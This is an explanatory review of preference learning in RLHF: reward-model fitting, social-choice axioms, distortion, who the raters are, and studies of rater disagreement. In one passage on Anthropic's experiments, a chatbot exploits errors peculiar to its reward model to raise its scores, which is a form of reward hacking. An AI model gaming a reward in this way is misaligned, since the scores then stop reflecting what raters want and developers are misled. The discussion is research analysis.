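The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest reply in some of its conversations and the less harmful one in others. Reward models could at first infer from the prompt which criterion applied, so the researchers hid it by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful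 reply.

| Reward model | Criterion in the training labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Matched raters on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
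| Ten levels, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One jailbreak was a request for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The bell-curve model gave the harmful article a higher mean score than the refusal but a wider range, because the article was helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other. Ranking the replies by their 1st percentile, the score each is 99% likely to exceed, put the refusal first.

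The improvement came from this cautious ranking. When replies were ranked by mean score, both distributional models preferred harmful ones more often than the standard model did. The method also detected that the criteria had been mixed. In the bell-curve version, differences between replies explained 53% of the variation in scores with mixed labels, compared with 89% with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone.

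This is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict between two instructions. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect disagreement between people, because the researchers created the conflict themselves, partly with labels from GPT-3.5. They also compared reward models' scores without training a chatbot on them. The method draws the scores of two replies, A and B, independently, so it can learn that opinions of both vary without learning that the people who like A dislike B.

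### Axioms that the fitting method breaks

Social choice theorists study mathematically how groups combine preferences. They judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied two of these axioms to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards put the replies in that order.

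In the three-reply example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, so the fitted order B, A, C breaks the second axiom. It satisfies the first because a reply that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every third reply, and so must have a higher Borda count.

Ge and colleagues proved that even Pareto optimality can fail when the reward model is less flexible. In their model a reply is a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. This resembles a reward model in which only the final layer is trained.

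A version of their counterexample uses two features, rhyme and humour. Three poems have rhyme values of 2, 1 and 0 and humour values of 1, 1 and 0. A majority values both features equally and ranks the poems in that order. A minority only wants less rhyme and ranks them in reverse. The best-fitting reward spaces the three scores evenly by giving rhyme a positive weight and humour none. Each poem is then given a near copy. The copy of the third poem has 0.01 less rhyme and 0.02 more humour, so both groups prefer it to the original. But the reward still depends almost entirely on rhyme, so the copy scores lower than the original.

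In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' published proof and say that the theorem still holds with the correct value.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure by the limit that disagreement puts on the size of the weights. When raters disagree, a large gap in reward between two replies adds a large loss for every vote that goes the other way. The fit is therefore shaped mainly by the comparisons that affect the total loss most, which are common comparisons and those between replies that differ a lot. A tiny difference has little influence, even when everyone agrees on it.

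They also proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward formulas, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their weights. For weighted sums, they restored Pareto optimality by changing the data, in an idealised setting where the differences between compared replies are all the same size and spread equally across every direction. Majority consistency can fail even then.

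These theorems show that failures are possible but don't show that they are common. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimous preferences become rare when there are many raters. They consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, a reply that is worse on every principle could still get the higher reward.

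Ge and colleagues propose an alternative based on the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat by majority vote. Their method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the replies that a weighted sum of features could rank there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This satisfies both axioms if each rater's own ranking also comes from a weighted sum of features.

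Nasipuri and colleagues dropped that condition and allowed each reply a small correction to its score. The corrections can always satisfy Pareto optimality, and they can satisfy majority consistency whenever the majority preferences form a ranking. They do not carry over to replies outside the training data, so the researchers also trained the weights to violate fewer preferences without corrections. On a real dataset that identified its raters, this training reduced violations of the two axioms by about 16% compared with the Bradley–Terry fit.

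Some developers already use the Copeland rule without naming it. Halpern and colleagues show that replacing each pair's votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model produces this rule. In the three-reply example, A would then come first, and the data would not show that 40% of raters ranked it last.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) reviews Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining preferences satisfies every reasonable axiom. One of Arrow's conditions is that the group's choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition, because A would have beaten B by 60% to 40% if C had not been a candidate. Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that meets this condition, respects unanimous preferences and always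 produces a consistent ranking must let one person dictate the result.

### How much satisfaction the fit can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how far a method can fall short of the highest possible average satisfaction. In their model, each user assigns every reply a private value between 0 and 1. Users choose between replies according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with a sharpness k that sets how reliably they pick the one they value more. (The paper calls this β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves.

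If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If users choose a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. Even with unlimited users, a method might deliver only 43% of the possible satisfaction.

The proof uses a case in which votes cannot distinguish the best reply from the others. With k = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of users value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. The few strong preferences for A exactly balance the many weak ones against it, so the votes on every pair of replies split 50/50, even though A's average value is about 0.023 and every other reply's is about 0.010.

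RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, roughly twice the limit. Gölz and colleagues proved that this distortion cannot exceed the square of the limit. In the 1% example, that upper bound is about 5.5.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point can greatly increase the loss. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a popular reply C, which the starting policy almost never writes. Most users love C, mildly like A and get nothing from B. A tiny minority loves only B. B can then beat C slightly more often than A does, and so get a higher reward than A. The policy can't move far enough to write C, so it moves to B, although A would satisfy users far more on average. In cases like this the distortion grows exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently.

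These are worst cases, and the exponential one arises only when the comparison data differ greatly from the starting policy's outputs. Collecting pairs from the current model, as many developers do, reduces that mismatch. Researchers do not yet know how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two match exactly.

### Lotteries and the worst-off group

The rules below give different results for the same three replies. For rules that depend on how much people like each reply, the table assumes values of 1 for a person's first choice, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the last.

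| Rule | Information it uses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry fit with equal pairs | Average win shares | B first |
| Copeland rule | The majority's choice on each pair | A first |
| Maximal lottery | Winning margins on each pair | A every time |
| Worst-off group | Separate scores for each group | B two-thirds of the time, A one-third |
| 1st percentile of a score distribution | The spread of each reply's scores | B first |

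A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to replies so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in head-to-head votes. If one reply beats every rival, the lottery always chooses it. The lottery mixes replies when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A, and the lottery gives each reply a probability of one-third.

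Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a chatbot. Its goal is a policy that no other policy within the same distance of the starting model would beat on average. The method uses predicted win rates for pairs of replies rather than a single score for each reply. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the limit on distance. The policy wins at least half of comparisons, on average, against the policy with the highest average satisfaction, which limits how far its own average satisfaction can fall below that maximum.

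A method with a better worst case can still give a worse result in some cases. With the table's values, the lottery's choice of A gives an average satisfaction of 0.6 and leaves 40% of people with their last choice, while the ordinary reward model's choice of B gives an average of 0.7.

The max-min approach maximises the reward of the worst-off group. It sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model to each, and then looks for the policy that makes the lowest group average as high as possible. In the table's example, both groups get an average of 0.67, and the result would be the same if the minority were 1% of raters. Someone has to decide how to put the groups on a common scale, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero and the choice of zero point for each group can change which one counts as worst off.

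A chatbot that can tell users apart may not need a single policy for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that learns different lotteries for users in different groups, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, and the policy is free to choose it, that group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss.

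In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The developer must name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. If group membership doesn't help predict people's preferences, the general limit on distortion still applies.

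### When averaging is defensible

Ge and colleagues place the standard fit in a long tradition of treating votes as noisy readings of a common truth. If raters all try to pick the more accurate of two tax answers but sometimes misread one, pooling their votes cancels many of the mistakes. Training the chatbot to reflect the minority's errors in some of its replies would make it worse. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise consider pooling reasonable when disagreement comes from error, but fragile when several answers are valid.

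Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a more exact result. Under mild further conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by their average value if individual judgments' deviations from those averages follow the same distribution for every reply and are independent across replies.

This condition can hold whether the deviations are mistakes or real differences in taste. Differences in taste do not distort the ranking if they are equally large for every reply and unrelated between replies. The Pell Grant example violates the condition because opinions about that one piece of information vary far more than opinions about the alternatives. Errors can violate it too, for instance if raters judge short answers reliably but often misjudge long ones. Even when the condition holds, someone must decide whether the average is the right target.

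Some vote patterns cannot be explained by one set of scores with Bradley–Terry noise. In the three-reply example, a 60% win for A over B and a unanimous win for B over C would imply that A almost always beats C, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Other patterns, such as the 50/50 votes in Gölz and colleagues' proof, are consistent with a single set of scores even when raters have different preferences. A developer can learn more by asking the same identified raters to judge the same replies again. If their answers change, error is a likely cause. Stable answers suggest lasting differences between people, though some raters may make the same mistake every time.

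## Company records and reporting on who the raters are

Which of two replies most raters prefer depends on who the raters are and what the developer has told them to look for. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta each published some information about the raters who helped train an early assistant. Those assistants are long obsolete, but the papers show how many decisions a company makes before it trains a reward model, from whom it hires as raters to which of their answers it keeps.

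### Screening, backgrounds and agreement

OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists four criteria for choosing them. The first two were how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and when ranking replies. The third was how well candidates answered delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. For the fourth, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, which partly made up for OpenAI being legally unable to hire by demographic group. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

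This test favoured people who already judged replies much as the researchers did. The reward model therefore probably learned some of the researchers' preferences, even on points the written instructions did not cover.

Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous demographic survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. About half the team did not respond, so these figures are only a rough guide to the people whose choices trained the model.

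The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a group from the same vendors without a screening test and did not use their judgments in training. This second group agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made the first group more uniform.

Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time. Leaving ties aside, 72.6% agreement could mean that raters split about 84 to 16 on every pair, or that they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The best possible predictor that doesn't know who is judging would be right 84% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy. If the pairs were similar, that could be almost as good as possible or 11 points short of it.

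When the researchers trained reward models on preferences from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the remaining fifth, accuracy fell only to 69.6%. The models had evidently learned mostly preferences that the team shared. But everyone on the team worked under the same instructions, so the test is weak evidence about the preferences of people outside the team.

Anthropic first recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk who held Amazon's "master" qualification, and later added freelancers from Upwork, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). When the team reviewed its early contributors, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. One person's dislike of rhyme could therefore noticeably affect how the reward model scored poems.

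The team screened these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not by their choices, on the theory that people who wrote well would also choose well. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The sample was small, and they suspect it was unrepresentative. The figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 73%, which measures agreement among raters.

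Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, possibly because training on many people's choices averages out individual lapses.

### Personal taste or a rulebook

Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Similarly, the reward models scored a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". Researchers had written both replies, so differences from the training data may also have contributed to the error.

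*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules that DeepMind researchers wrote for a chatbot called Sparrow, including a ban on claiming to have feelings or opinions. The researchers drew on published work about harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about legal, medical and financial advice. Raters did two jobs. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had.

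The two jobs trained separate reward models, one for preferences and one for rule-breaking. A rater who enjoys a chatbot that talks about its feelings can pick such a reply in the first job and still report it as a violation in the second. The developers then decide how much each judgment counts. Raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, even when they were judging a single short one.

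OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT combined rules with personal judgment. Contractors were to put truth and harmlessness first, except when one reply was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from an assistant trying to help them with the task.

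Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023). Raters wrote a prompt, saw two replies and chose one, following separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. When a rater chose an unsafe reply over a safe one, the team left that comparison out, because it believed people would prefer the safer reply. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but the filter also removed sincere preferences.

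All four projects had gaps of this kind in their data, and the gaps reflect different decisions about which judgments to count.

| Project | What raters judged by | Judgments missing from the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | Written instructions, with personal judgment for close calls | Ties, and prompts that raters skipped as unclear or beyond their expertise |
| Anthropic's assistant | Mostly their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful" | The weakest preferences |
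| Sparrow | Overall preference in one task, a single rule in the other | Tasks that raters skipped for their own well-being |
| Llama 2 | Meta's guidelines for helpfulness or safety | Choices of an unsafe reply over a safe one |

Meta kept the near-ties that Anthropic would have dropped. It also used the strength of each preference, which most training discards, by changing the loss to

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

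The margin m was larger when the rater had marked the chosen reply as much better, which pushed the two scores further apart. The helpfulness model matched raters on 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better" but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". The model therefore learned little from near-ties, which is a reason to drop them. But a pair that is a close call for each rater may also be one on which raters are divided, and dropping such pairs makes the raters look more united than they are.

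### Later disclosures

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar annotation process, with longer prompts and replies. The team reviewed incoming labels for quality and gave raters systematic feedback. The feedback can correct careless mistakes, but it also teaches raters the developer's standard, so later labels may follow that standard more closely than earlier ones.

The people who write a labelling guideline can also shape the reward when no person sees the preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, language models labelled pairs using nearly the same guideline as the human annotators. The prompt listed the qualities that a good reply to the request should have and could include up to eight worked examples.

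Companies have also confirmed in general terms that people still review conversations. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors helped improve training data and that the company limited the personal information they saw. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that Anthropic uses human review for users who turn on the relevant setting and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

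### Project Lily

A leak gave much more detail about one current project. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the users' prompts. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the investigation, reviewers first write down what the user was trying to do, then criticise several versions of the reply and score each from 1 to 7.

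Reviewers cannot see usernames, but they see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the user lives. They therefore know more about the user than InstructGPT's contractors did, though they still have to guess what the user would have liked.

The guidelines mostly concern manner. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that reviewers mark down flattery, emojis, patronising tones and invented personal experience. ChatGPT may write that it "found some information", but not that it likes to do something "as a chef". Reviewers flag only obvious factual errors. They apply these standards whether or not the user would have liked an emoji, so a high score mainly shows that a reply fits OpenAI's current view of how ChatGPT should write.

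Contractors who read users' private ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* attributes this figure to a reviewer in North America. It adds that the contractors work through Mercor and the recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles, and that the leaked material does not name the model they are helping to train.

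Tom's Hardware reports that one reviewer also said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. These two problems would affect the data differently. If the rules allowed a fish emoji in the goldfish poem one month and forbade it the next, the same reviewer would give the same poem a lower score the second time, which is preference drift caused by the instructions. If a single version of the rules both allowed and forbade the emoji, two reviewers could follow different instructions, which would look like rater disagreement.

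A reward model trained on all these scores without their dates or guideline versions would learn an average of the old and new standards. Storing the guideline version with each score would let a developer separate the two problems and relabel or discard old examples.

One person's account cannot show how often the rules changed or how many scores would have differed under the earlier version. But the account is plausible, because OpenAI described something similar in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues revised the instructions for InstructGPT's contractors during the project when parts proved confusing or inconsistent. They also stopped asking contractors whether a reply was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the reply.

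Privacy settings help determine whose conversations reach the reviewers. OpenAI's setting allowing this is on by default for consumer accounts, including paid ones, and off for business and educational customers. Anthropic's reviewers see only conversations from users who have opted in. Even perfectly consistent reviewers would therefore be judging replies to a selected group of people.

### What weekly refreshes fix

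For about five weeks, Anthropic updated its reward model and chatbot roughly once a week and gave the new chatbot to its crowdworkers. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 it already had. Meta also collected Llama 2's labels in weekly batches. Both companies did this to keep the reward model accurate on the chatbot's latest replies.

In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, a reward model failed on new replies even though the raters had not changed. They split one dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a chatbot to maximize the first model's scores while using the second to score the same chatbot. The two models' scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave the chatbot higher scores than the second did, because the chatbot was exploiting errors peculiar to the first model. Preference drift is unlikely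 to explain the gap, since both halves came from the same pool of data.

New labels also reflect the raters' current tastes and instructions, but the old labels stay in the data unless the developer removes them. Llama 3's team collected preferences in six rounds. It trained the reward model on all the preference data available and used only the latest batches for DPO, the method that trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs. If 60% of raters had preferred the rhyming goldfish poem in each of five equal rounds and 40% in the sixth, the pooled share would still be about 57%. The reward model would score the rhyming poem higher, while DPO on the last round would train the chatbot towards the looser one. Using only recent data is better if tastes or rules have changed, but worse if the sixth round's result was due to chance.

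Refreshing the data can also make it harder to tell what caused an improvement. Anthropic's pool of workers changed during the project, and the team thought the pool's quality had probably risen, which makes it harder to estimate how much the weekly updates helped. In a separate comparison, the measured differences between chatbots were smaller than in an earlier experiment. The team attributed this mainly to a change in how it generated replies, but also suggested that workers used to better chatbots might have come to expect more. If so, this would be a small example of a chatbot changing the preferences it is trained to satisfy.

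A new version of a chatbot can also lose an ability that people still value. The third version of Llama 2's chatbot was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Its training had used only replies sampled from the second version. The team suspected forgetting and began to include the best replies from all earlier versions, which helped. Someone who saw only the finished chatbots might have mistaken the lost ability for a change in raters' preferences.

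### Whether strain affects raters' labels

The work itself might also change raters' judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material changes what raters reward. Under this hypothesis, strained raters would favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. If so, chatbots trained on their ratings should show this pattern mainly on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all on neutral questions.

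Their model multiplies f, the share of labels that come from strained raters, by δ, the change in those raters' chance of picking the comforting reply, to get the change in that chance across all labels. For example, if strained raters supply 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply, a pair that would have split 50/50 splits 53/47 in favor of the comforting reply. The reward model then scores that reply 0.12 higher. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to write either reply, training with a KL weight β of 1 makes it write the comforting one 53% of the time, and training with β = 0.1 raises that to about 77%.

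Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Raters working under the same strain also provide less independent evidence. In the same illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The average shift stays the same but becomes harder to estimate.

The arithmetic is sound, but it would apply equally to any consistent shift, including one caused by a new guideline, so it is not evidence that strain has this effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge that no one has yet measured the size of the effect in real RLHF systems. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material, high quotas and little support. The predicted direction is also uncertain,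 since a tired rater might prefer the shorter reply.

Company records show that some preference work involves upsetting material. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies, warned them about the content and encouraged them to switch tasks if they wished. DeepMind had a policy of paying raters at least a living wage, surveyed their well-being, limited how much data it collected on sensitive topics and let them skip tasks without penalty. These measures may reduce strain, but when people can skip tasks, those most upset by a topic contribute fewer judgments about it. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey, 18 said they enjoyed the work and none disagreed that the pay was fair, though unhappy contractors may have been less likely to reply.

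A company could test whether raters' judgments shift during a session by showing them the same pairs early and late, in random order and under fixed guidelines. Some research datasets identify each rater, but outsiders usually can't get records of what raters saw beforehand. In a project like Lily, where the rules reportedly keep changing, a gradual shift in scores would not be enough to tell whether raters were worn down or following new instructions.

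## Rating studies of disagreement and inconsistency

To separate disagreement between raters from inconsistency in each rater's own judgments, researchers need several people to judge the same replies and each person to judge some replies more than once. Companies seldom publish labels in that form, but a few research datasets identify every rater.

### Preferences by person, country and topic

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched the British and American samples to census figures and set quotas elsewhere so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

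Participants first described their background and values in a survey. Most then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something tied to their values, and two about a subject that divides their community. Up to four language models, from a set of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a good reply. The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation. A pseudonymous ID links each score to that person's survey answers.

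People already differed in the survey over how important it was for a chatbot to match their values. The average rating was 54 out of 100, and answers spread widely. Most agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 for these qualities.

The team ranked the models by how often their replies outscored those of other models. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, LLaMA 7B seven places lower in Asia and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa.

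Those regional shifts are suggestive at best, because random samples of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings, and people in different places raised different subjects. Stronger evidence comes from participants who happened to ask nearly the same thing. Seven religious and seven irreligious people asked some version of "Does God exist?", and people in clusters like this one still differed over which replies they liked.

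Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. An all-male group tended to pick a model that suited the population less well than a representative group's choice. An all-white group's choice suited the population as a whole slightly better than a representative group's, but suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model was people's favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others, compared with 25% by chance. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated, so it probably understates how much preferences vary worldwide.

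The replies shown to participants also limit how much disagreement a study can find. If both goldfish poems had been neat rhymed couplets, nobody could have voted for a looser one. In PRISM's later turns, participants compared two replies from a single model, and their scores differed less than when they compared replies from several models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that language models give similar answers by default, which makes it harder to learn what different people want. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied candidate replies for their Community Alignment dataset. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi and Portuguese. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset has enough judgments per person to help model individual tastes.

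### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two existing datasets. Four raters had compared each of the 10,000 pairs of replies in MultiPref, and three to five had scored each of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The study counted a pair as contested if raters favoured different replies and at least one of them felt strongly, which was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

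They then read random samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, seven of which are in the table. The shares overlap because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot-pot styles | 20% | 32% |
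| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other plays along | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Style of refusal | Two ways of turning down a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mistake that some raters missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

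Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The examples make this plausible, since neither the short nor the long answer about the necklace is wrong. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and when three of them classified the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately. They also didn't ask the raters to judge the pairs again, so some who preferred the short answer might have picked the long one on another day.

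### Reward models on contested pairs

A reward model that reflected disagreement would give similar scores to the two replies in a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. They measured how well the gap between the two scores separated contested pairs from the rest, on a scale where 1 means contested pairs always have smaller gaps than the others and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

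On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the one trained on every rater's label scored 0.44. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.48 and 0.49, respectively. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. A large gap between a model's reward scores for two responses therefore did not indicate that raters agreed.

A Bradley–Terry fit can reproduce a 60/40 split when it has many votes on the same pair. Here the reward model had only a few votes per training pair and had to predict from the text alone whether people would split over a pair it had never seen. Training on every label made it less confident, including about pairs where raters agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average probability it gave the reply it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

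The same tests also check distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues had tried only on a conflict they created themselves. On real disagreement, their bell-curve method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, slightly better than guessing. But it predicted individual raters' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, about ten points below the ordinary reward models. Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using ties and the strength of each preference, and by allowing for raters' tendency to judge similar replies alike. Their version scored 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy. Another version, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. A developer could use such a model to flag pairs for a closer look, but it would still miss many contested ones.

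Replacing human raters with a language model does not solve the problem. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that human raters disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When raters disagreed over whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Finished chatbots also give much less varied answers than people do. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected ten people's choices on each of 2,262 social dilemmas, such as whether to help a friend study or sleep before an exam. They asked 25 language models for advice 20 times per dilemma. Where people split evenly, more than 91% of a model's answers, on average, recommended the same action. When the researchers took one answer from each of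 ten model families, at least 83% still agreed.

We would expect this if developers trained policies on a single reward with a small β, but the study did not compare models before and after RLHF, so the result may have another cause. The researchers had also told the models to commit to one action. As Taubenfeld and colleagues point out, it isn't obvious that a chatbot should vary its advice to match a divided public. But if it never does, it may push millions of users toward the same choice on questions where people are evenly split.

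### Prompts with several acceptable replies

A forced choice can hide agreement as well as disagreement, because a rater who would be happy with either reply must still reject one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues let people accept as many replies as they liked. They based their prompts on Malaysian forum and podcast discussions about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each replied to every prompt, and three participants judged each reply acceptable or unacceptable and gave a reason. The final data covered 107 prompts and 20 participants.

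On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies each had the support of two or more participants. Picking one winner per prompt would discard the other supported replies. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

The 79% figure cannot show that participants agreed on which replies were good. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence because they sometimes explain what made a losing reply acceptable, but Chua and colleagues present these only as illustrations.

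Choosing one winner per prompt also exaggerated the differences in support. Replies in position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although participants had accepted B slightly more often than A overall. Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no unique winner.

A reward model trained on all these judgments would not necessarily discard the runners-up, since it could give two equally popular replies equal scores and the policy could then keep writing both. The study did not train a reward model to test this. Its clearest lesson is that when a rating form requires a choice, nobody can tell from the data whether the rater would have accepted both replies.

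### Curating disagreement away

Many developers treat conflicting labels as errors. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to add them back for their study. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes curation on a far larger scale. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training.

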